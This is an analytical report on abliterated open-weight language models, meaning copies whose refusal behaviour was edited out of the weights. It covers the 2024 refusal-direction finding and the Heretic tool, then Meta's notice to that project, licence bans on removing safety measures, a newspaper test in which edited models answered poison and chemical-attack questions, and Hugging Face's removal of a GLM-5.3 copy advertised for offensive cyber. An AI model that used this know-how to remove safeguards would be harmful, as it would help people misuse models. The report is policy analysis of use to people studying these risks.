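# How Open-Weight Developers and Model Hubs Responded to Abliterated Models

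## Abliterated models and the responses open to developers and hubs

A large language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn its input into text. Its developer sets these weights by training the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer access only through a website or a programming interface, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. People can run these open-weight models on their own hardware and change them, and the developer cannot see what they do. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.AI's GLM are well-known open-weight families.

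Before release, most developers train a chat model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on making explosives at home. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also screen inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it loses those controls when the weights go public. A developer can ship a separate filter with the weights, but users can leave it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The trained refusal is part of the weights themselves, so the protection it offers depends largely on how hard it is to remove.

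A derivative is a model made by changing another model's weights. People make derivatives for ordinary reasons, such as improving a model in a language its developer neglected, and share them on model hubs, which are sites that host models for download. The most important hub for this subject is Hugging Face, a New York company that Nvidia agreed to buy in August 2026. An abliterated model is a derivative whose maker has weakened or removed its tendency to refuse requests by editing the weights directly, without retraining. (The word combines "ablation" and "obliteration".) "Uncensored model" is a broader term that also covers models whose makers removed refusal by further training.

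The number of abliterated models has grown quickly. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (NPR, May 31, 2026) reported over 6,000 on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by the AI news site Transformer, gave a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure two months' growth, because NPR's covers only abliterated models, while Stokel-Walker's includes any model tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic (Heretic is a tool that automates the edit). The tenfold rise in NPR's own figures is a better guide to growth. However, those figures count listings, which can include repackaged copies of the same model, and they don't show how many people use the models or for what.

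### The 2024 finding

The method comes from a June 2024 paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. At each step of processing a request, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In every model, the team found a single direction in that space on which refusal largely depended. Suppressing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. A Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. A small edit to the weights made the suppression permanent.

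The edit did little damage. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, compared with 79.9 before the edit. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the same model went from 61.8 to 59.5. Abliteration may degrade larger models more. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, describes abliterating the biggest models as uncertain and often harmful to their performance.

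Researchers have since found that the single-direction account of refusal is too simple. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work that found many directions able to control refusal, and other work that found models represent "this is harmful" separately from "I should refuse". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, though steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. These findings do little to help developers, because the edited models still do what their makers want. In the pilot test reported in *Guardrails Under Test*, two models with their safety training removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of harmful requests, while full refusals made up 57 percent of responses across all 27 models.

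The finding was awkward for anyone publishing weights because the edit is easy to make and a developer cannot recall a published file. The edit needs no retraining and no collection of harmful answers to train on, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. Casper and colleagues illustrate the recall problem with two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If someone finds a fault in such a model, the developer can publish a better version, but people can keep using the old one.

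### What a developer or hub can do

The possible responses range from free to very expensive for the developer, and the cheap ones come too late to change what the model can do.

A developer can **tolerate the copies**. This takes no effort and prevents nothing, but there is a case for it. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help with catching bad actors and with cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter of the counterterrorism research centre NCITE said that police might use one to simulate an attack. A developer may also judge that its model adds little to what a determined person could already get elsewhere. An outside observer can't tell a developer who has weighed all this and decided to accept abliterated copies from one who has never thought about them.

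If a developer's licence terms forbid removing safeguards, it can demand that people stop. How far this reaches depends on the licence. For *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), researchers made versions of several models with refusals removed and wanted to publish them. Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that sets few conditions, allowed this. Google's use policy for Gemma forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters", so they withheld their versions of Gemma 2 27B. Someone else had already put an abliterated copy of that model on Hugging Face, so one was available despite the policy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also note, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, that use restrictions do not reliably survive when people upload derivatives of a model.

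A hub can take down a derivative, at the developer's request or under its own rules. It can also gate the repository, requiring users to log in and accept conditions before they download the files. Neither step reaches copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere, which is why 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) attributes these models' continued availability to redistribution. Gating can also restrict very little. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* put five edited versions of one model, for which it had found no earlier public abliteration, behind a gate set to approve everyone automatically.

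Removal still has some value because it makes abliterated models harder to get for people who can't make their own. Tse and colleagues observe that once a more capable team has stripped a model of its safeguards and re-released it, users with few resources don't need to modify anything themselves. A hub that made such releases harder to find would mainly inconvenience casual users and would hardly affect capable teams. However, the hub would first have to identify the releases, and Casper and colleagues say that platforms of Hugging Face's size struggle to identify models that break their rules.

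Developers can test a misused version of a model before release. In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer trains its own model to be as harmful as possible and measures what a misuser could get from it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the AI company Thinking Machines did something similar in 2026 for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company trained variants to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The variants gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered, and the company released the weights.

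A test of this kind doesn't change the model. It can only inform the decision to publish, and its reliability depends on how hard the testers try to elicit the model's worst behavior. Casper and colleagues report that the field has no standard procedure and that results vary with the settings testers choose. Comparing a new model with those already released creates another problem. Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. That is a sensible question about one release, but if every developer asks it, each new model raises the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk that look acceptable individually can add up to a large one.

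**Developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data.** Abliteration removes a model's refusals but adds no knowledge, so a model that never learned how to culture a pathogen still can't provide the instructions. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering out a whole scientific field can give lasting protection, and cite one project in which filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. Keeping the computation that low made the filter imprecise, so it also removed many harmless documents.

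Even when filtering removes material on biological weapons from the training data, a model can still answer questions about them if the user supplies a textbook or paper containing the answer. Filtering can remove knowledge, but it does not seem to work well on tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking is hard to filter because much the same material covers attack and defence. Developers also have to decide what to filter before training, and a developer who discovers after a long training run that the filter missed something may have to train the model again.

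Researchers have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to keep working after someone changes a model's weights. A safeguard that held would be the most direct answer to abliteration, because the developer could publish the weights and the model would still refuse. So far, none has held for long. According to Casper and colleagues, papers proposing defences often report that a model withstood hostile training on thousands of examples or more, but the best defences that other teams have attacked lasted only several hundred steps. Stronger safeguards also tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Most of the tests involve further training, so passing them does not show that a model would withstand a direct edit to its weights. Casper and colleagues expect that enough training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the attack more laborious.

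Developers can **stop releasing weights**. This is the only response that keeps the weights out of the public's hands, but it gives up the benefits of openness: outside scrutiny, research that needs access to a model's internals, and use by people who must keep their data on their own machines. It also doesn't affect models already published or a competitor's next release.

Staged release is a milder version, in which the developer widens access step by step and may or may not publish the weights in the end. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, write that the company first had security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and released the weights last. The delay gives defenders time to find and patch weaknesses before attackers have the model. It does not stop people from editing the weights once they are released.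 Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face was hosting abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 by early October.

### Telling a response from a coincidence

Developers have tried nearly everything on this list since 2024, but not necessarily in response to abliterated models. Most of the measures would make sense even if nobody had ever abliterated a model. A company might filter its training data because it fears jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering), or withhold weights to protect its sales.

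A developer's or hub's own documents are the best evidence of why it made a change. The change counts as a response to abliterated models if the developer or hub wrote there that refusal removal was a reason for it. The link is weaker if the change only came after abliterated models appeared, even soon after, or would only help against abliteration.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* clearly passes this test. In it, Thinking Machines writes that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release", and gives this as the reason for testing versions of Inkling that no longer refused. The staged release of GLM-5.3 is a weaker case. Tse and colleagues attribute it to dual-use risk, since the same abilities serve attackers and defenders, and a developer could worry about that even with refusal fully intact. Their framework comes closer to passing, because it recommends full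 release only where the risk remains acceptable for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants" as well as for the original. However, this recommendation does not establish that Z.AI changed any release because of such variants.

Even a document that passes may have been about something other than abliteration, because further training also removes refusal, and researchers knew this before abliteration. In October 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported that training a model on ordinary, harmless data could accidentally weaken its refusal. The same month, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reduced the refusal rate to about 1 percent for less than $200 and urged developers to assess this risk before publishing weights. 10a Labs found that at least one maker of uncensored models was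 sharing further-trained models on Hugging Face by January 2024, five months before the paper on the refusal direction.

Arditi and colleagues wrote that their work "marginally lowers the bar" for removing a model's refusals and does not substantially alter the risk of publishing weights. They were probably right about what a skilled attacker could do, but the growth in the number of tagged models since then suggests that they underestimated how much a simpler method would matter for everybody else.

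When a developer writes that people can strip the safeguards from its model, the statement usually applies to both abliteration and further training. Thinking Machines, for example, cites the 2024 paper in a passage on what researchers learn from access to weights, but it removed refusal from its own test versions by further training. Its document is good evidence that refusal removal changed how a developer prepares a release, but much weaker evidence that abliteration alone did.

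## Model licences and Meta's 2026 notice to the Heretic project

In May 2026 a firm acting for Meta emailed a legal notice to the Heretic project, whose software automates abliteration. The project deleted the Llama derivatives from every model repository it controlled and set up a mirror of its source code in Germany. Heretic only abliterates models, so the notice targeted abliterated copies more directly than did the tests Thinking Machines ran before releasing Inkling. Meta's reasons for sending it are hard to establish.

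In 2025, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a tool that automatically searches for good settings for abliterating a model. Before that, people usually chose by hand how strongly to edit each part of a model, and after a poor choice the model still refused or no longer worked well. The Heretic Project also ran an account on Hugging Face to "publish and curate high-quality abliterated models", and invited anyone who had contributed code or published a well-received model made with the tool. Other users uploaded models under their own accounts, which the project did not control.

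The project announced the notice on Reddit, and most of the details come from other sites' summaries of that post. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that a "services provider" representing Meta sent the notice and that the project replied that it was "recanting" its Llama derivatives. AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* says the project removed the models to comply with the notice's demands. Neither summary names the firm, gives the exact date, quotes the notice or identifies the licence term or law that Meta relied on. AI-RADAR interprets the episode as a company protecting its intellectual property. Meta may have objected to the models' missing refusals, the use of its brand, or both.

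The announcement was sarcastic. It called Llama one of the 200 best language models, behind 168 others on the LM Arena leaderboard, and promised to help keep AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity". Techyon reported that promise as sincere, which is a reason to be careful with the rest of its account.

In a separate GitHub post that does not name Meta, the Heretic Project declared itself "under attack" and reviewed how easily someone could shut it down. The German mirror, on the code host Codeberg, was read-only. Nearly all the models made with Heretic were on Hugging Face, though a few people had copied some to ModelScope, a Chinese hub. Only Weidmann could change the main code. The project later put its releases on IPFS, a file-sharing network with no central host, which was easy because each is only a few hundred kilobytes. These measures protected the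 tool but did not restore the Llama models that the project had withdrawn. Weidmann ended work on Heretic on 28 November 2026, and other developers continue it in a fork, a separate copy of the code with its own maintainers.

Other people's abliterated Llama models stayed up. After the notice, Hugging Face still listed askalgore's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-heretic*, whose tags include "abliterated" and "uncensored". It also listed an abliterated Llama 3 from May 2024, an abliterated Llama 4 Scout, and a Llama 3.3 derivative made with Heretic that had 99,400 downloads. Featherless, a company that runs models for customers, still offered one of the Heretic project's own models on its page *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-heretic* (2026). If Meta wanted to remove abliterated Llama models from the internet, sending one notice to one project was a poor way to do it. Meta may have chosen Heretic because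 the project was prominent and had a maintainer it could reach, but nobody outside Meta has shown that.

### The Financial Times test

On 25 May 2026 the Financial Times published a test of Heretic that it had run with Alice, an AI security company. The Irish Times reprinted the article as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). A journalist removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, and the edited model then answered a question about a poison's lethal dose that the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

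The test confirms that removing refusals had become quick enough for a reporter to do. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the edited models are, because reference books list lethal doses of well-known poisons and the article does not compare the models' answers with search engine results. The stories about child abuse need no such comparison, because the output itself is the harm.

Weidmann told the newspaper that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Weidmann also reported abliterating Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These figures are the developer's own, and the download total does not measure how many people used the models.

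Google replied that abliteration "is a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its own models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. This reply was unusually direct, since companies more often refer to "removing safeguards" in general. But Google did not mention any changes it had made or planned because of abliteration. Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said Meta assesses open models before releasing them and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, said it bans content that directly supports active attacks but allows source code that could help someone develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. Alice had not told any of the three companies about its findings before sharing them with the newspaper.

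### What the Llama licences forbid

Anyone who downloads a Llama model accepts a licence and an acceptable-use policy. The licence grants rights, sets conditions on sharing, and makes the policy binding.

The sharing conditions in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* are light, and none of them prevents anyone from publishing an abliterated model. People may modify the model and publish the result if they pass on the licence, display "Built with Llama", keep a copyright notice in a text file and start the new model's name with "Llama". The first Llama 3 licence, from April 2024, required "Llama 3" in the name, and Meta shortened this to "Llama" with version 3.1. As between Meta and the person who makes a derivative, that person owns the changes.

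The naming rule obliges people who publish abliterated copies to advertise Meta's brand, even though the Llama 4 policy forbids them to present the output of software "designed to generate unlawful content" as associated with Meta or Llama. The rule is also easy to get wrong. The name of the Heretic model that Featherless listed begins with "Meta-Llama", copying the way Meta named its own files. Read literally, the rule prohibits this, and the trademark permission in the licence covers the word "Llama" for this purpose, not "Meta". The name could have been a simple ground for a legal complaint.

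The acceptable-use policy matters more, and it changed between versions. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and the policy for Llama 3.1 both list harmful uses, such as violence, fraud, malware and weapons development, but neither forbids removing the model's refusals. A person could abliterate Llama 3.1 and use it to write crime fiction without breaking the policy.

Meta closed that gap with Llama 3.2, released on 25 September 2024 (*Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement*, 2024). The accompanying policy added a prohibition that Meta has kept in later Llama versions. In Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), it is clause 1(h), which forbids people to deliberately bypass or strip out "usage restrictions or other safety measures", or to switch on features that Meta has turned off. The clause covers people who "facilitate" such actions as well as those who carry them out.

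Read naturally, clause 1(h) forbids abliteration regardless of how the model is later used. Someone accused of breaching it could make two arguments. The first is that the clause covers removing safety measures only when doing so is unlawful for some other reason, because Meta placed it in a list headed "Violate the law or others' rights". The second is that "safety measures", which the policy never defines, could mean separate filters rather than behaviour trained into the weights. I find neither argument very strong.

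A clause that covered only unlawful removals would add little to the policy's general ban on illegal activity. The trained refusal is also the main safety measure that users can remove from a downloaded model.

The clause would help Meta act against abliterated models, but its wording doesn't show that Meta wrote it in response to them. Llama 3.2 came out three months after the paper by Arditi and colleagues, which suggests a connection. However, the wording applies equally to removing refusals by further training, which researchers had demonstrated in 2023. Meta was also revising its terms because Llama 3.2 was the first Llama to accept images.

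The Llama version matters for the Heretic notice because at least one of the project's models derived from Llama 3.1, whose policy has no such clause. Meta would have needed another argument against that model, such as its name, a missing notice, or the claim that publishing a model that refuses nothing facilitates the harmful uses on the list. It could have cited the clause against a Llama 3.3 or Llama 4 derivative. The clause also applied to the Llama 3.3 model that the Financial Times edited. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers who want to do something the terms prohibit to send a detailed request for permission.

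### Gemma, the permissive licences and Apertus

Google's terms for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are much like Meta's. The Gemma Prohibited Use Policy forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters" and deliberately driving the model to act against the policy. Like Meta, Google put the clause in a list of bad conduct, here "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities", so whether it covers harmless removals is just as arguable. Google's terms are stricter about copies, because anyone who shares a derivative must bind each recipient to the use restrictions through an enforceable condition. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", although it has no practical way to reach a file on somebody's own computer.

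Google knew about abliteration, and its earlier licence had a clause that forbade it, but Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, which contains no list of forbidden uses. Weidmann abliterated the model 90 minutes after its release without breaking the licence.

Many of Meta's competitors had never had such a clause. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, Mistral has used the same licence for many of its models, and DeepSeek's R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 carry the MIT licence. Apache 2.0 requires people who share a modified version to include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. MIT requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. However, Mistral reserved some larger models for research or paid use, and DeepSeek's first V3 release came with use restrictions that the company later dropped.

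In April 2024, Stanford CRFM (2024) published a figure listing models released without an acceptable-use policy, several of them under Apache 2.0. One developer advised in its documentation against using the model in "human-facing interactions without further guardrails and user consent", but ignoring such advice does not breach a licence.

Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, combines the two approaches. Version 1.5, released in October 2026, is licensed under Apache 2.0, but the download is gated, and users must first accept an acceptable-use policy. The gate records their acceptance, so the developers can show that a particular account agreed to the policy, which is useful evidence in a dispute. But Apache 2.0 lets that user publish an ungated copy, which others can download without agreeing to the policy.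 It is also unclear how far accepting the policy can limit the freedoms that the licence grants at the same time.

### The same edit under different terms

Someone could abliterate several models in the same way, upload them to a public hub with correct names, notices and copies of the licences, and do nothing harmful with them. The legal position of the edit would still differ from model to model.

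| Edited model | Terms | Does sharing it breach the terms? | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Llama licence and a list of harmful uses | Not clearly | Meta, if it can show facilitation of a harmful use |
| Llama 4 | Llama licence and a ban on removing safety measures | Probably | Meta |
| Gemma 2 | Gemma terms and a ban on circumventing safety filters | Probably | Google |
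| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | No | Nobody, as long as the notices are in order |
| Apertus 1.5 | Apache 2.0, with a policy accepted at the download gate | Not the licence, but possibly the policy | The Swiss developers, against the person who accepted it |

Where the uploader lives can also matter. Meta's Llama 4 policy withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union, and the Llama 4 models Meta released are multimodal. An uploader in Berlin therefore has no licence to edit them, and Meta could object on that ground without mentioning refusals.

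The Qwen row matters most in practice, because a person who wants a model without refusals and would rather avoid legal trouble can choose one whose licence allows the edit. By 2026, some of the strongest open-weight families had such licences. Meta's clause makes abliterated Llama models riskier to share, but it does little to limit the overall supply of abliterated models. A hub can still remove any of the five under its own rules, whatever the licence allows.

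### Why developers seldom enforce these terms

Meta has enforced its rights on a much larger scale before. In March 2023, after the weights of the first LLaMA leaked, it sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a project that helped people download them. In a note attached to Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), GitHub says it applied this single complaint to a network of 403 repositories because Meta had alleged that all or most of the copies infringed to the same extent. But those repositories were linked copies of one project, and Meta had not licensed the public to use the weights. Abliterated Llama models are separate uploads by many people who start with permission to modify the model.

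Finding the uploader is one obstacle. Usernames such as askalgore do not identify anyone, and a developer would generally need a court order or subpoena to get any email address the hub holds. The uploader may also live in another country.

Copyright is another problem, because courts have not settled whether it protects model weights. US law protects works of human authorship, and some lawyers and programmers argue that nobody can hold copyright in weights because they are numbers that a computer produces during training. Developers can reply that people make creative choices in selecting the data and designing the training. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host that receives a valid complaint removes the file to protect itself from liability. The uploader can then file a counter-notice, and the host may restore the file unless the complainant sues. To keep an abliterated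 model offline against a determined uploader, Meta might therefore have to ask a court to rule that its weights are protected. Losing would weaken the licences on all its models.

Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Meta asks users to accept its terms before they download Llama from its official pages on Hugging Face. However, the Heretic model on Featherless was derived from a copy that another company, Unsloth, had uploaded, and someone working from such a copy may not have seen Meta's form. Under Meta's policy, anyone who uses Llama 4 agrees to the policy, but a court might not accept that a person can agree to terms just by running a file.

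Even a developer that wins in court gains little. Lawyers are expensive, it is hard to prove what one abliterated copy cost the company, and the usual remedy is to delete a file that somebody else can recreate in minutes. A notice costs less, and it works when the recipient would rather comply than fight, as the Heretic project did. The prospect of a notice may also influence people with reputations to protect. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* withheld its edited Gemma 2 models because of Google's policy, although Google had made no threat. The terms seem to have the most effect on careful people, who are the least likely to misuse a model.

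### Filters outside the model

Meta has long advised developers not to rely on a model's refusals alone. It told people who build products on Llama to add safeguards around the model, and in December 2023 it released one of its own, Llama Guard. This is a separate language model that labels a user's request, or the main model's answer, as safe or unsafe according to a list of hazards, so that the product can block anything labelled unsafe. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's documentation for a model it released in August 2026, likewise advises developers to deploy the model "not as an endpoint in itself" but within a system that has additional guardrails.

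This is sensible for a company serving the public, and it helps even against abliteration. If an employee installed an abliterated model in a customer-service chatbot, Llama Guard would still check the chatbot's inputs and outputs, because editing the chatbot's model does not change Llama Guard. Akerman, a US law firm, drew a similar conclusion from the Financial Times test. It advised organisations to treat trained refusals as removable and to rely on their own controls, including checks on whether staff were using modified models.

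A person running an abliterated model at home can leave the filter off. Apache 2.0 does not require a filter, and a licence that did would face all the enforcement problems described above. Meta's advice assigns responsibility to the businesses that deploy its models, which can do some good, but it does nothing to prevent private misuse.

When Meta tested Muse Glimmer's safety in common uses, it included filters on requests and answers, so those results reveal little about an abliterated copy. The tests of the model's knowledge are more relevant. On VCT, a test of practical virology, Muse Glimmer scored 37.0 percent, against 43.5 percent for Gemma 4 31B and 48.0 percent for the much larger Kimi K3. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats. That argument still holds if the refusals are removed but, like Thinking Machines' case for Inkling, it depends on a comparison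 with models already released.

### What Meta has released since the notice

With Muse Glimmer, Meta returned to open weights after a period of keeping its newest models closed. The model has 30 billion parameters, runs on a single consumer graphics card and is licensed under Apache 2.0. Three months after the notice to Heretic, Meta had therefore published a model whose licence allows anyone to abliterate and share it.

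Commercial pressure explains the change better than any new view of abliteration. Developers had disliked the Llama terms for years. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* objected to Meta's use of the term "open source" for models with such restrictions. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the new licence as a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, summarises a report that presents the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. A ban on removing safeguards would have given developers another reason to choose a competitor.

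Meta gave a more principled account in an essay of more than 6,000 words published alongside the release. In it, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called for "balance of power as the foundation of safety", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. The idea is that wide access to strong AI is a protection because it stops a few companies or governments from controlling it. Someone who believes this can accept abliterated copies because the benefits of wide access outweigh the harm. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) notes that the essay also set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models.

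The same August announcement promised the weights of a much stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks, and Meta released them on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end desktop computers. This time Meta used its own Muse Model License, which has commercial terms but lets many developers use the model for free. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that the weights were available from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Hugging Face. Unsloth's compressed copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, keeps the same licence label.

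Meta wrote that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it had therefore given Muse Spark Open additional safety training. Meta did not mention people removing refusals, and the additional training is poorly suited to stopping them because abliteration undoes this kind of training.

The concern is more serious for Muse Spark Open than for Muse Glimmer. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers the original version hosted on Meta's servers, judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the "high risk" category before safeguards. Meta considered the remaining risk acceptable after adding several layers of protection, and cited the model's strong record of refusing dangerous requests in chemistry and biology. An abliterated copy on a private computer would have neither those layers nor the refusals. Meta states that Muse Spark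 Open met its framework's thresholds for release, but this is reassuring about abliterated copies only if the assessment holds without the refusals.

Meta has kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons. Security could include the risk that people would remove the model's refusals, but it could just as well mean the model's hacking ability or the protection of Meta's own technology.

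## Hugging Face's content policy and the GLM-5.3 removal of October 2026

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an abliterated copy of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it "for offensive cyber". A second abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same uploader stayed up, as did several models that other people were promoting for hacking. Hugging Face's content policy partly explains why it treated the two GLM-5.3 copies differently, but the company has not explained the rest. The licence can't account for the difference, because both copies came from the same original.

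### What the policy forbids

Hugging Face announced its content policy in June 2023, a year before the paper on the refusal direction. The announcement, *Announcing our new Community Policy*, emphasised consent, both to what users see and to how content on the site represents people. Consent is a useful test for a fake nude photograph of a real person who never agreed to it, but it is little help with an abliterated chat model, because the model doesn't depict anyone.

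The rules on hacking are more relevant. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, quotes two of them in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. One prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and the other prohibits content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", such as viruses and trojans. Clear violations are subject to immediate action.

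Neither rule fits abliterated models well. The first depends on what the maker designed the model to do, and people remove refusals for many reasons. The second seems to have been written for ordinary software. A general-purpose language model produces malicious code only when somebody asks for it, and most of its users may be asking for help with harmless tasks, such as spreadsheets.

The policy also restricts hate speech, harassment, terrorist content, non-consensual sexual content and any sexual content involving minors, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. The restrictions quoted in these two records do not mention refusals, safety training or abliteration. Stokel-Walker also notes that removing a model's safeguards does not necessarily mean designing it for an attack.

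Another clause is more relevant to abliterated models. Before uploading anything, and models in particular, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, as ConductAtlas quotes the clause. This covers what a model could produce, regardless of its maker's intent. Refusals help stop a chat model from producing such material, as the Financial Times test of Gemma 3 showed. Someone who removes them without adding other protection has arguably increased the risk they are required to minimise.

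Hugging Face evidently doesn't read the clause that way, or it would have had to remove thousands of models. The clause may also apply only to Australian users, which is how ConductAtlas' index describes a duty of this kind.

### What the policy leaves to judgement

In an explanation of its flagging system, Hugging Face wrote that "in prioritizing open science, we examine potential harm on a case-by-case basis". If users flag a model as high risk, the company considers making it less visible in the site's feeds, asking the uploader to make it private, or gating it. The content policy also allows the company to remove content and to suspend or close accounts.

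ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* describes another clause, which lets Hugging Face moderate content outside the listed categories if advances in AI create new risks. The company could therefore start removing abliterated models without rewriting its policy, and uploaders can't know in advance when it might do so.

Anyone can report a repository. Hugging Face's *Moderation* tells users to choose a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and write a description, after which the site opens a public discussion. This is fair to the uploader, who can answer the complaint there. But anyone who wants to report a hacking model has to do so where its users can see the report, and some people will prefer not to.

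The policy has changed little while abliterated models have spread. The version that ConductAtlas archived in August 2026 is dated 10 April 2025, so Hugging Face seems to have revised the text at least once after announcing it. ConductAtlas began tracking the policy in May 2026 and had recorded no change by 21 October. Hugging Face therefore removed the GLM-5.3 copy under existing rules, and nothing in the archived text suggests that it wrote any of them with abliteration in mind.

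### The October removal

The uploader used the name Audnai and called the model "penclaw-GLM-5.3-abliterated-for-offensive-cyber". Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker, writing for Transformer, asked why it had removed this model and not others.

Audnai's other models were still available when the article appeared on 11 November. One was "penclaw-GLM-5.3-abliterated", which has the same name as the removed model without the last three words. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and Audnai claimed that it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Another was an "unrestricted" version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

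The two GLM-5.3 copies make a fairly good test of what Hugging Face objects to. They had the same uploader and original model, and their names describe the same edit, but one name also stated a purpose, and that copy disappeared. If Hugging Face had objected to the missing refusals, it would have had the same reason to remove both. Thousands of models on the site also carry tags that openly declare the missing refusals, which supports this reading, because Hugging Face could have found them by searching for those tags if it had wanted to remove them.

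But a stated purpose was not enough to get a model removed. Stokel-Walker found a GLM-5.3 derivative, uploaded by dealignai, that described itself as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claimed that in tests it had generated working keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types), ransomware and tools for guessing passwords by brute force. This claim is more specific than the name of the model that Hugging Face removed. The site also hosted an abliterated DeepSeek model with "Cybersecurity-Unleashed" in its name and a collection called "CyberStrike-OffSec".

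"Offensive security" is a common name for the legitimate work of penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. They need tools that work, and Hugging Face may have accepted that some of the surviving models were for penetration testers. That would not explain why it rejected Audnai's, since "offensive cyber" could describe the same work.

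The evidence fits a weaker version of the purpose reading. Advertising a model for attacks seems to put it at some risk of removal, while abliterating it seems to create very little risk. Whether Hugging Face acts may then depend on whether somebody reports the model. This is an inference from a single removal, and the two GLM-5.3 copies also differed in that the surviving one had a gate. Hugging Face lists gating among its remedies, so it could have asked for the gate, but Audnai could also have added it unprompted.

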